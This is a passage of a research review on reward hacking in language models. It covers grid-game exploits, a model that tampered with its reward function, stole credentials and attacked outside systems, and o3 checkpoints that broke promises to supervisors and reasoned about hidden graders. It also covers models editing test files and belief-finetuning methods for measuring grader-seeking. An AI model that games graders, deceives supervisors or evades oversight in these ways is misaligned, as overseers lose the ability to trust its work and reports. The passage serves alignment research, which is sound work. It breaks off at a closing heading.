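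Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted nine small grid games for testing AI safety so that language models could play them as text. In one, Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. The *observed* reward counts the plants that look watered, and the *hidden* reward measures how well the agent did the real job. Four models played without any training on the games:

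| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The gaps for three of the models are consistent with them using the bucket, but they are poor evidence that the models were pursuing reward. The prompt gave them the grid, their own symbol and the available moves, and didn't mention a goal or a reward. They also weren't good at tampering, as their observed reward fell short of the possible maximum of around 55. They may have misread the grid. In another game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked into a tile that could shut it down because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

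Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any models on Tomato Watering, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning would strengthen the use of the bucket. They did train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the other games. In one, the agent should drive laps around a track and gets reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models moved back and forth over a single arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the game, earned an observed reward of 24. Training therefore gave the models almost no reason to prefer laps, and they kept the first behavior that earned reward. A small training bonus for varied output didn't change this, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent.

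In another of these games, a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward counts the penalty either way. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10 in two of three runs, while the 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao see the same exploit in both. The gap is about 15 for each model, but the larger model's observed reward was close to the maximum of about 40, which would fit a model that took the shortcut mainly when no supervisor was present. Such a model would be responding to information about what earns reward. A habit triggered by two cues, the shortcut and the supervisor, would produce the same behavior.

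### A model that tampers in unfamiliar settings

The model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments is the hardest case to explain as a narrow habit. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026) found that it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In a simulation of a real security incident, it attacked the program that installs software packages, stole credentials, searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for the answer key and tried to hijack the grader. In another simulation, it was told it had access to the real internet, and everything outside the test was off limits. It attacked other organizations' systems even after describing them as real.

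The version of the model from before training on hackable environments never carried out unauthorized attacks, so that training is the likely cause. The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The attacks took many steps in systems that looked quite different from a folder of tests, so a habit such as "edit the failing tests" wouldn't produce them. A broader habit, such as removing whatever prevents a passing result, might.

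Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Turner's criteria, but it is debatable whether it meets them. Anthropic picked the environments because they were hackable, which may not count as standard reinforcement learning. Only the tampering with the reward function and the attempt to hijack the grader clearly satisfy the condition about influencing the reward signal. Stealing an answer key leaves the signal alone, since the model gets a high score by submitting the right answers. It is also unclear whether the model would choose the signal over the task as consistently as Turner requires. Even if it did, it might be imitating the cheating machines it had read about, which is the possibility his second question is meant to rule out.

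## Whether behavior follows what the model believes its grader rewards

A model that hijacks a grader may be pursuing a high score, or it may have learned to remove any obstacle to a passing result. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same, because only a model that pursues reward should then behave differently.

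In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deception) published an experiment in which they taught two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. They then measured how much the copies' behavior differed.

### Why the researchers did not put the belief in the prompt

A simple test is to tell the model what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues tried this with short Python exercises. They added a note that the grader rewards one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer another, and they reversed the preferences in half of the prompts. They gave these prompts to two checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from early and late in a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at the model's capabilities.

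Both checkpoints leaned toward the grader wherever the note appeared, but neither consistently leaned further. The early checkpoint leaned further when the note was in the system's or developer's instructions. When the note was in the user's message, the lean against users was 56 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one, and the lean against leadership was about 50 for both. The late checkpoint also followed unrelated instructions less reliably, which would weaken its response to any note.

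GPT-5.5, a newer model that had gone through safety training, was less consistent. With the note in the user's message, it favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a short label that mentioned a "subtle bug", it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points. In one transcript, it considered whether the grader's preference was a trap to test whether it would put its grade above OpenAI. A model that rejects the stated grader because it expects a hidden evaluator to approve is still seeking approval, so its answer alone doesn't show whether it is pursuing reward.

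### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented texts that treat a claim as true. The texts include company memos, news stories and academic papers. One is a script for a programming video containing the claim that solutions written in a certain style pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The researchers used about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens, for each claim. The documents describe what graders and others prefer, but the researchers left out examples of models acting on those preferences because the trained model could simply have imitated them.

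The claims concern three choices of Python style that have no right answer. A program can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a loop, put text in single or double quotes, and either catch errors or stop as soon as one occurs.

Højmark and colleagues first used documents to teach one claim at a time to models they had trained to please a particular party. The results did not reveal which party a model was trying to please, because each model changed its behavior by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European regulation requiring list comprehensions, concluded that leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. A model that only wants to help users could similarly infer that if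 graders reward comprehensions, users probably like them too.

The solution was to set two parties against each other. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature, such as comprehensions, and another party prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse this. If the feature appears in a share $R_1$ of the first copy's answers and a share $R_2$ of the second's, the gap between the copies is

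$$R_1 - R_2.$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the other party has a negative gap, and one with a fixed preference for comprehensions has a gap of zero, however strong the preference. The other party is users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The researchers included the law as a control because they expected it to matter least.

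Højmark and colleagues' shorter account defines the gap as this plain difference. The full paper mostly compares the logarithms of the odds that an answer contains the feature, which gives the *log-odds gap*:

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

The researchers measure the gap in log-odds because a feature that already appears in 95% of answers can rise by only 5 more percentage points, even if the model responds strongly to what it believes its grader rewards. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so the gap can still grow there. To avoid infinite values, the researchers add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it to each count.

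The stretching also magnifies noise. If a feature appears in 4 of 300 answers from one copy and 1 of 300 from the other, the log-odds gap, with one added to each count, is $\ln\frac{5}{297} - \ln\frac{2}{300} \approx 0.93$, from a difference of three answers. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend when they recomputed their main comparison with plain differences, so the noise doesn't undermine the overall result, but it matters for some of the smaller ones.

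### Models with a known loyalty

A measurement like this could favor the grader regardless of the model's goal, for instance because documents about graders are more memorable. To test for this bias, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. They instructed the model to act for the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership in tasks where these parties disagreed. They kept the attempts that followed the instruction, rewrote the reasoning to present pleasing that party as the model's own goal, and trained a separate copy of the model on each party's set.

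On short Python exercises, the gaps favored the right party for all three organisms. The gap between grader and user was 81 points for the grader-pleasing organism. The method also identified the right party for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing organisms on three other coding evaluations. It failed for the user-pleasing organism, which slightly favored the grader over users on all three.

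Højmark and colleagues attribute the result to the user-pleasing organism itself. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and its training had taught it to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The user-pleasing organism also learned its role least well. It named users as its priority in 82% of direct questions, while the grader-pleasing organism named the grader in 99%. Training did move the user-pleasing organism's gap toward users on all four evaluations. The method is therefore more credible for comparing a model with an earlier version of itself than for determining which party a single model serves. A gap slightly in the grader's favor could come from a model that developers had trained, with limited success, to please users.

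The documents also weakened the loyalty that the researchers were trying to measure. Before reading them, each organism acted for its own party in about 70% of a separate set of conflicts. Afterwards the figure was 37% to 46%, still about three times the rate for either other party. A measurement that weakens loyalty this quickly could underestimate it, although loyalty from modest finetuning is probably easier to weaken than loyalty from a long training run.

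### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, all from before any safety training. With three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions for each pair, they needed $3 \times 6 \times 2 = 36$ finetuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in all. They tested these on 14 evaluations, four of which were the coding evaluations they had used on the organisms. The other ten put a small programming task inside a scenario, such as an opportunity to disable an oversight monitor, and the researchers scored only the style of the code.

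Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. If training had merely made o3 more obedient to whatever it had read, those gaps should have grown too.

The researchers estimated the probability that each gap really grew. For all three pairings with the grader, the estimate rounds to 1.000. For the control pairings it was 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98 (users against European law), so the gap probably grew in at least one of them too, though by less.

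The rise was clearest on the short exercises and on a task about keeping promises, where the probability that the gap had grown was at least 0.99 for every pairing with the grader. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank, with a probability of only 0.17 that it had grown. On programming exercises that the model worked through with tools, the probabilities were only 0.60 to 0.81. Across the ten scenario tasks, the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader. Højmark and colleagues don't know why the rise varied this much. One possibility is that the model rarely recalls the documents on some tasks.

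These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for chance differences between finetuning runs, because the researchers trained each model only once. In an earlier check, they repeated one setting five times and got final rates within 4 points of each other, but those runs shared over 80% of their documents, so fully separate runs would probably vary more. Such noise might explain an odd result on one task, but it is unlikely to explain a rise that appears against all three parties and on most tasks.

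The late checkpoint might also have remembered the documents better. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often while working, even in reasoning of the same length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly. The probability of a rise was still at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. This check is limited because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten scenario tasks.

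The transcripts complicate the description of o3 as siding with the grader against its developers. While working, the models mentioned the grader's preferences but hardly ever those of users, leadership or European law. In one example, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotes and used them, without recalling that leadership wanted double quotes. That model was sensitive to its grader, but it didn't knowingly defy anyone. Arguably, which preferences a model considers is part of its disposition, and a model that considers only its grader's is reason enough for concern. But this example can't show what the model would do if it considered both preferences.

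### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues tested a more serious choice with documents about honesty. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave the models a programming task that requires a restricted file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model must promise a supervisor never to use it, so it can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

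| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds gaps follow from the rates:

$$\text{late: } \ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 1.901 + 2.314 \approx 4.2$$

$$\text{early: } \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \ln\frac{0.24}{0.76} \approx -0.405 + 1.153 \approx 0.75$$

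Swapping the two sets of documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about 2 early on. The late checkpoint mostly acted against leadership's wishes in both conditions, breaking promises when leadership wanted honesty and keeping them when leadership wanted the task finished, so a wish to please leadership can't explain the result.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Nearly all of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. We would expect this if the late checkpoint had already assumed that finished tasks score well. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent in its thinking.

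In one late transcript, the model recalled that leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model gave up. It made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. They found a similar pattern in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators: the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

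These tasks resemble the situations in the documents much more closely than a Python exercise resembles an essay about quotation marks. The copies may therefore have learned something fairly specific about agents that face an obstacle, as well as a general belief about the grader. That would not explain why the same documents changed the late checkpoint much more than the early one. The result is also a problem for anyone who relies on honesty tests, because a developer who saw only the copy that broke 9% of its promises would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

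### Models trained to hack

Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to change the test files. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to hack faster than Kimi K2.5 and wrote more openly about reward, which matches its larger rise.

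A habit of editing tests can't produce this result, because the documents never mentioned the exploits that the models had learned, and writing a comprehension doesn't require cheating. Training that rewarded cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to anything they believed about a grader, including which code style it favors. The original gpt-oss-120b's 33 points also matter because OpenAI has released that model to the public.

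The evidence from Kimi K2.5 is weaker. On the promise task, its gaps were small or negative, with wide margins of error. The model almost never caught errors in that task, whatever the documents had taught it, so one of the three styles contributed mostly magnified noise.

The finetuning also changed the hacking. After finetuning on the documents, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, the same rate as the unmodified model. It still passed a deliberately impossible test by writing the expected answer into its program in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the unmodified model. The method assumes that finetuning changes only the belief in question, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't broadly compare the models before and after on unrelated tasks.

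### Thinking about graders without being told to

The o3 results fit with what the model wrote during the same stretch of training. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as described, such as whether hidden tests will catch a workaround. Reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the oversight or can't tell whether it is in training or in use.

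Metagaming became more common in o3's reasoning during capabilities training, in both alignment and capability evaluations. In the alignment evaluations, o3 remarked that the task looked like an alignment test in 2% of samples at first and 20.6% later, although it wasn't training on such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a task where o3's reasoning stayed about the same length. OpenAI found that o3 increasingly used odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

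One comparison suggests that the model's reasoning about being evaluated was more than a verbal habit. OpenAI told the model in one version of a question-answering task that scoring above a threshold would stop its deployment, and in another that scoring below it would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. A verbal habit should have become more common in both.

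A model can reason more about its grader without acting on that reasoning more often. In a task where o3 could give a safety board false copies of its earlier answers, it reasoned more and more about what the environment might reward, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking in the training environments also remained rare throughout, so o3's growing attention to graders can't simply be a by-product of learning to cheat.

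Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the late checkpoint and the released o3. On the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model adopted better motives in that task or stopped writing such thoughts down.

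Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 4.8, describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity to look for thoughts about graders that the model doesn't write down. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

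Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that weren't, and that this distinction grew over training. The researchers then *steered* the model, which means adding a pattern to its internal activity to strengthen or weaken an idea, in this case the idea of a grader. Weakening it reduced behaviors that graders seemed to encourage and lowered the model's reward in training. So awareness of a grader was at least partly causing the model's behavior.

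The effects were mostly superficial, such as fewer habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehavior. Awareness of a grader was also weaker in deployment than in training. When Anthropic made training environments look more like real use, some of the same coding behaviors changed considerably even though awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the environment must matter too. Steering also can't show whether the model uses the idea of a grader to work out what would score well or whether the idea triggers a fixed style.

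### Exploiting flaws that training never rewarded

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made a similar change to a model's beliefs. They invented 52 flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' answers. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher marks to recipes that contained chocolate and to Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and lower marks to advice to see a doctor. The researchers taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 flaws through synthetic documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. They left the other five out of this training.

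Only after training had rewarded the model for exploiting other flaws did it exploit the five it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Reading the documents had not made it more likely to exploit those five, so knowing about the flaws wasn't enough. The training alone wasn't enough either, because the model exploited flaws much less when the researchers left out the documents and kept the rest of the training. Two other ways of choosing the five gave similar results.

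Marks and colleagues also used the prompt to describe new flaws in reward models. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models gave higher scores to, say, answers with needless blocks of code, and then answered a question about a different article. After training, it often included the supposedly rewarded feature in its answer, more so than when the article attributed a preference to another group, such as mathematicians. This difference makes it unlikely that the model had merely become more suggestible.

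If the model had learned only 47 separate habits, it would not have exploited another flaw in the grader that it had just read about. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general policy of doing what graders like, provided that the model has beliefs about what they like. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Marks and colleagues chose flaws that all had the same explanation, taught the model that explanation, and gave it tens of thousands of examples of the flaws being exploited. Flaws in real graders are less well documented, and each may have a different explanation.

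The model's behavior also reveals little about why it acts that way. The researchers asked four teams to find out why it behaved oddly. The three teams with access to its training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed, partly because it couldn't rule out that developers had directly trained the model to have each of its quirks.

### "Do what is graded" as a learned habit

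Together these experiments rule out one form of the heuristics view, at least for the models and tasks involved. If a model were following a fixed habit such as "use comprehensions" or "edit failing tests", there would be no gap between the copies, but the late o3 checkpoint had a large gap on most tasks, and so did the gpt-oss-120b hacker.

These experiments do not rule out a more flexible heuristic, such as "when you recall what is being graded, do that". A model following this rule would show a gap in every one of the experiments, and it could do so without having any goal. The rule could arise in the way Turner describes, if training had rewarded the model thousands of times for noticing a stated criterion and meeting it. Højmark and colleagues would still call such a model a reward-seeker.

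Following this rule and wanting approval would lead to different behavior when pleasing the grader takes effort. A model that only acts on criteria it recalls wouldn't go looking for them, and it wouldn't work out a new way to score highly if the usual one stopped working. In most of Højmark and colleagues' tests, pleasing the grader took no extra effort, since a comprehension is as easy to write as a loop, so even a faint preference could decide the choice. The promise task is more demanding because the model has to deceive a supervisor, but the late checkpoint did that at about the same rate before it had read any documents.

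Some evidence points to more than a passive rule. In tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, where the model could run commands, o3's checkpoints searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts, and the late checkpoint did so more often. But a habit of exploring folders before starting work would also turn up such files, and the researchers' count included cases where the model came across a grader by chance and then read it.

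The gap also falls far short of the behavior Turner's forecast concerns, in which a model interferes with the reward signal and chooses it over the task. None of the copies had to interfere with the signal to please the grader. In the style experiments, the program worked whichever style the copy used. In the promise task, the late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task, so pursuing reward conflicted with honesty but not with the task.

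Højmark and colleagues caution that the rise over training comes from one run of one model family, and that the tasks were mostly short and simple, unlike the long autonomous projects where a model's motives matter most. They add that the comparison covers only the parties they thought to include, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, might influence the models more than the grader does.

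If a developer applied the method to a new model and found no gap, the result would be particularly hard to interpret. The model might be indifferent to its grader, or the documents might not have instilled beliefs that it uses. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and even then, models that could state a belief when asked often failed to use it in more complex tasks. A more capable model might also notice that its new beliefs were artificial. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 transcripts for such suspicions and found one, from a reward hacker that wondered whether what it remembered about the grader was a red herring. The search could detect only doubts that the models wrote down.

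## What each explanation predicts when a flawed reward is corrected

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader. Developers more often fix a flaw in the grader itself and go on training. Suppose the coding model now edits its tests in 90% of attempts, and the developers respond by making the training program restore the original test files before scoring. Editing the tests then earns 0, while an honest repair still passes half the time. A model that edits out of habit should react differently to this change than one that edits to get reward.

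Psychologists have long used a similar test on animals. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, experimenters make the food worthless to it and check whether it keeps pressing. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats pressed less after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training. Psychologists call the behavior goal-directed if the rat stops and habitual if it keeps pressing.

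Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a test for AI agents. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make the outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is now worthless. Finally, they would test both copies without feedback, so that they can't learn from the test. Schulz and Scheuber haven't run this experiment.

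### Predictions for five cases

A terminal reward-seeker pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one pursues it to achieve something else, such as avoiding modification. In each case below, editing the tests no longer earns reward in the original setting.

| Case | Model run by heuristics | Terminal reward-seeker | Instrumental reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the change, no retraining | Keeps editing | Stops, and does whatever it now expects to score | Stops, if the score still matters to its further goal |
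| Retraining in the same setting | Editing fades step by step | Stops once it learns of the change | Stops once it learns of the change |
| A setting without retraining | Edits if the old cues are there | Edits if it thinks edits still score there | Edits if they still score and getting caught wouldn't hurt its further goal |
| A new flaw in the grader | Misses it, unless an old habit happens to exploit it | Exploits it after noticing it | Exploits it if that serves its further goal |
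| Convinced that nobody is grading | Keeps its habits | Has no reason to edit or to try hard, so other tendencies take over | Pursues its further goal directly |

These predictions apply only to pure cases. A model with a flexible heuristic such as "do what is graded" would stop editing when it read about the change, just as a model pursuing reward would.

Behavior in a setting that retraining didn't cover is especially hard to interpret, because both explanations can predict the same thing. Suppose the developers protect the test files in Python projects but forget about JavaScript. A model with a habit may go on editing JavaScript tests because retraining changed its response only to Python cues. A reward-seeker will go on editing them because it correctly believes that this still earns reward. Højmark and colleagues expect this to limit alignment training. If developers train against a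 reward-seeker's misbehavior, the model may learn only what they reward in that setting and keep the same underlying preferences.

### How fast a habit fades

The formula for test editing also describes how a habit disappears. With rewards of 0 for editing and 0.5 on average for fixing, the average change in the logit at each step is

$$a\,p(1-p)(0 - 0.5) = -0.5\,a\,p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.9$ and $a = 1$, the first step lowers the logit by $0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.045$. The logit starts at $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ and has to reach 0 for the model to edit half the time. The steps get larger as $p$ approaches 0.5. Treating them as a continuous process gives the approximate number of steps needed to fall from $p$ to one half:

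$$n \approx \frac{1}{a\,d}\left[\,2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}\,\right],$$

where $d$ is the reward for fixing minus the reward for editing. For $p = 0.9$, the bracket is about 13.3, and dividing by 0.5 gives about 27 steps. For $p = 0.99$, the bracket is about 108 and the answer is about 216 steps.

The table shows how the number changes if the bugs are harder or if the developers penalize editing instead of just not rewarding it.

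| Starting rate of editing | Honest repairs pass 50% of the time | Honest repairs pass 10% of the time | 50%, with a penalty of 1 for editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 steps | 133 steps | 9 steps |
| 99% | 216 steps | 1,082 steps | 72 steps |
| 99.9% | 2,026 steps | 10,128 steps | 675 steps |

A strong habit fades slowly because an episode with a reward of 0 changes nothing under Williams's rule, so a model that edits the tests for no reward does not become less likely to edit them again. The habit weakens only when the model fixes the bug and passes, which happens about once in 200 attempts if it edits the tests 99% of the time. Practical algorithms usually subtract the average reward first, so an unrewarded edit does make editing less likely. This makes training less noisy, but the average change is the same.

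If the model can't fix the bugs at all, $d$ is zero and the habit doesn't fade. This helps explain why Wu and Tang's models went back to rewriting their tests when their honest programs rarely passed.

Deleting bad examples has a similar limitation, because it doesn't train the model against the behavior. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), researchers finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. On 150 new tasks that a model could game, the finetuned model scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, compared with 20.9 for the original. Leaving out 151 of the demonstrations changed the score by only 0.2 points, so the other 454 were enough to teach the behavior.

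The rate of editing also never reaches zero. It takes another 216 steps to fall from 50% to 1%, and if the flaw reappears, the model can return to editing half the time in about as many steps.

A reward-seeker that learns of the correction can change its behavior without further training. If its instructions state that the training program restores the test files, it can go from editing them 90% of the time to almost never editing them, starting with its next attempt.

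### How the two can be mistaken for each other

A policy doesn't normally see its reward, so a reward-seeker that isn't told about the correction still expects edits to pass and keeps editing. Training then lowers its editing rate from 90% to 50% in about 27 steps, just as it would for a policy acting on habit, so the two can look alike.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a weak habit can disappear quickly enough to look like a deliberate switch. A model that edits 60% of the time falls below 50% in four steps, and with a learning rate of 10, so does even one that edits 90% of the time. A fast change is therefore informative only if researchers know how fast the same model loses a habit unrelated to reward.

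Telling the model about the change creates another problem. A note that editing no longer earns reward can sound like a request not to edit, so a model that edits out of habit may stop because it also habitually follows instructions. Researchers can reduce this problem by making what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want, as Højmark and colleagues did.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest a further control, which they call a *told copy*. This is the model from before training, with a description of the training, or the training examples themselves, in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, then the information in the prompt is enough to produce the behavior, and the experiment can't show that training did anything more. They reviewed 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them, including Anthropic's 2024 reward-tampering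 study, and found that none used a told copy.

They consider intervening inside the network the most informative test. Researchers would silence the pathway that leads directly from a cue to a response and see whether the agent became sensitive to the outcome again. The agent's input would stay the same, so what it had read about habits couldn't explain a difference. But this experiment works only if the network has separate components for habits and goals, and nobody has identified such components in a model that edits its tests.

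The length of training doesn't settle which explanation is right either. The rat experiments suggest that long training produces habits, but Schulz and Scheuber report five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people this way. In o3, the trend went the other way, with the late checkpoint responding much more strongly than the early one to changed beliefs about the grader.

In one transcript from the same research, a model appears to switch its behavior to match a grader without any retraining. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behavior is. A fixed habit of answering the user's question wouldn't produce this answer,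 though a habit of meeting any stated criterion would.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The oldest evidence comes from agents that couldn't read about a change in their reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), for example, a coin-collecting agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level after the researchers moved the coin, even though running there no longer reliably earned a reward.

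The rate at which such an agent collects the coin is a misleading measure of whether it wants the coin, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

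Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels, which made them much more likely to go for the coin. If an agent that always runs right misses the coin in about 40% of those levels, it loses reward in only 0.8% of all episodes, so a small but consistent difference in reward was enough to change the agents' behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also learned to collect it wherever it was, so placing it randomly across the whole level wasn't necessary.

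However, these agents saw the varied levels from the beginning, so the result shows that a little variety can prevent a bad habit, but not that the same amount would remove one that had already formed. The extinction formula suggests that removing an established habit would take longer, because an agent that nearly always runs right rarely tries anything else.

Variety helped less in the cheese mazes, where agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the researchers varied its location across quite a large region. In a third game, the agent got reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

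These results favor heuristics in settings without retraining, but reward-seeking was hardly an available alternative for agents with no concept of a grader.

### Training on honest answers only

Correcting the grader may not be enough to stop reward hacking, even if it makes no further mistakes. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one wrong test. For example, one test expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

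The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, because otherwise it would get no reward. With this prompt, it hacked in 28% of its answers. They then kept only honest answers, sampling up to ten times per problem to get one, and checked them with a language model and by hand. They finetuned the model on these answers without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

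After finetuning, the model hacked more on new problems of the same kind. Finetuning on honest answers with the original prompt reduced hacking, as one would expect.

The likely reason is that the honest answers came with suspect reasoning. In that reasoning, the model mentioned the tests 50% of the time, stated an intention to pass them 32% of the time, and noticed that one was wrong 20% of the time. In one case, it considered a workaround for the wrong tests and then wrote correct code. Training on that answer reinforces considering workarounds as well as writing correct code.

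A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can raise the rate of hacking. Let $q$ be the probability that the model thinks about passing the tests, and suppose it hacks in 50% of those cases and in 2% of the others. If $q$ is 10%, it hacks in $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 6.8\%$ of its answers. Suppose training on honest answers lowers the hacking rate when the model thinks about passing the tests from 50% to 30%, but raises $q$ from 10% to 50%. The model now hacks in $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 16\%$ of its answers.

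The same training should reduce hacking in a model that already thinks about the tests nearly all the time, because $q$ can hardly rise. Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they finetuned other models on the same data. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates of hacking before the training. Every model still hacked more after this training than after training with the original prompt.

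None of the models in the table of predictions should hack more after training on honest answers alone. Turner, who mentored the project, thinks the result supports the idea that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. A reader of the study pointed out that the result supports a narrower claim. Training makes a written line of reasoning more likely, but the update favors the easiest way to produce that text, which may not be the internal computation that originally produced it.

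The effect is also compatible with reward-seeking, since reasoning about which tests will pass is similar to reasoning about the grader. The experiment also differs from a typical correction of a flawed reward because it used finetuning on 146 examples instead of reinforcement learning, and it depended on removing the prompt that had encouraged hacking. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They didn't test whether the answers without the reasoning would have the same effect.

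### What safety training leaves behind

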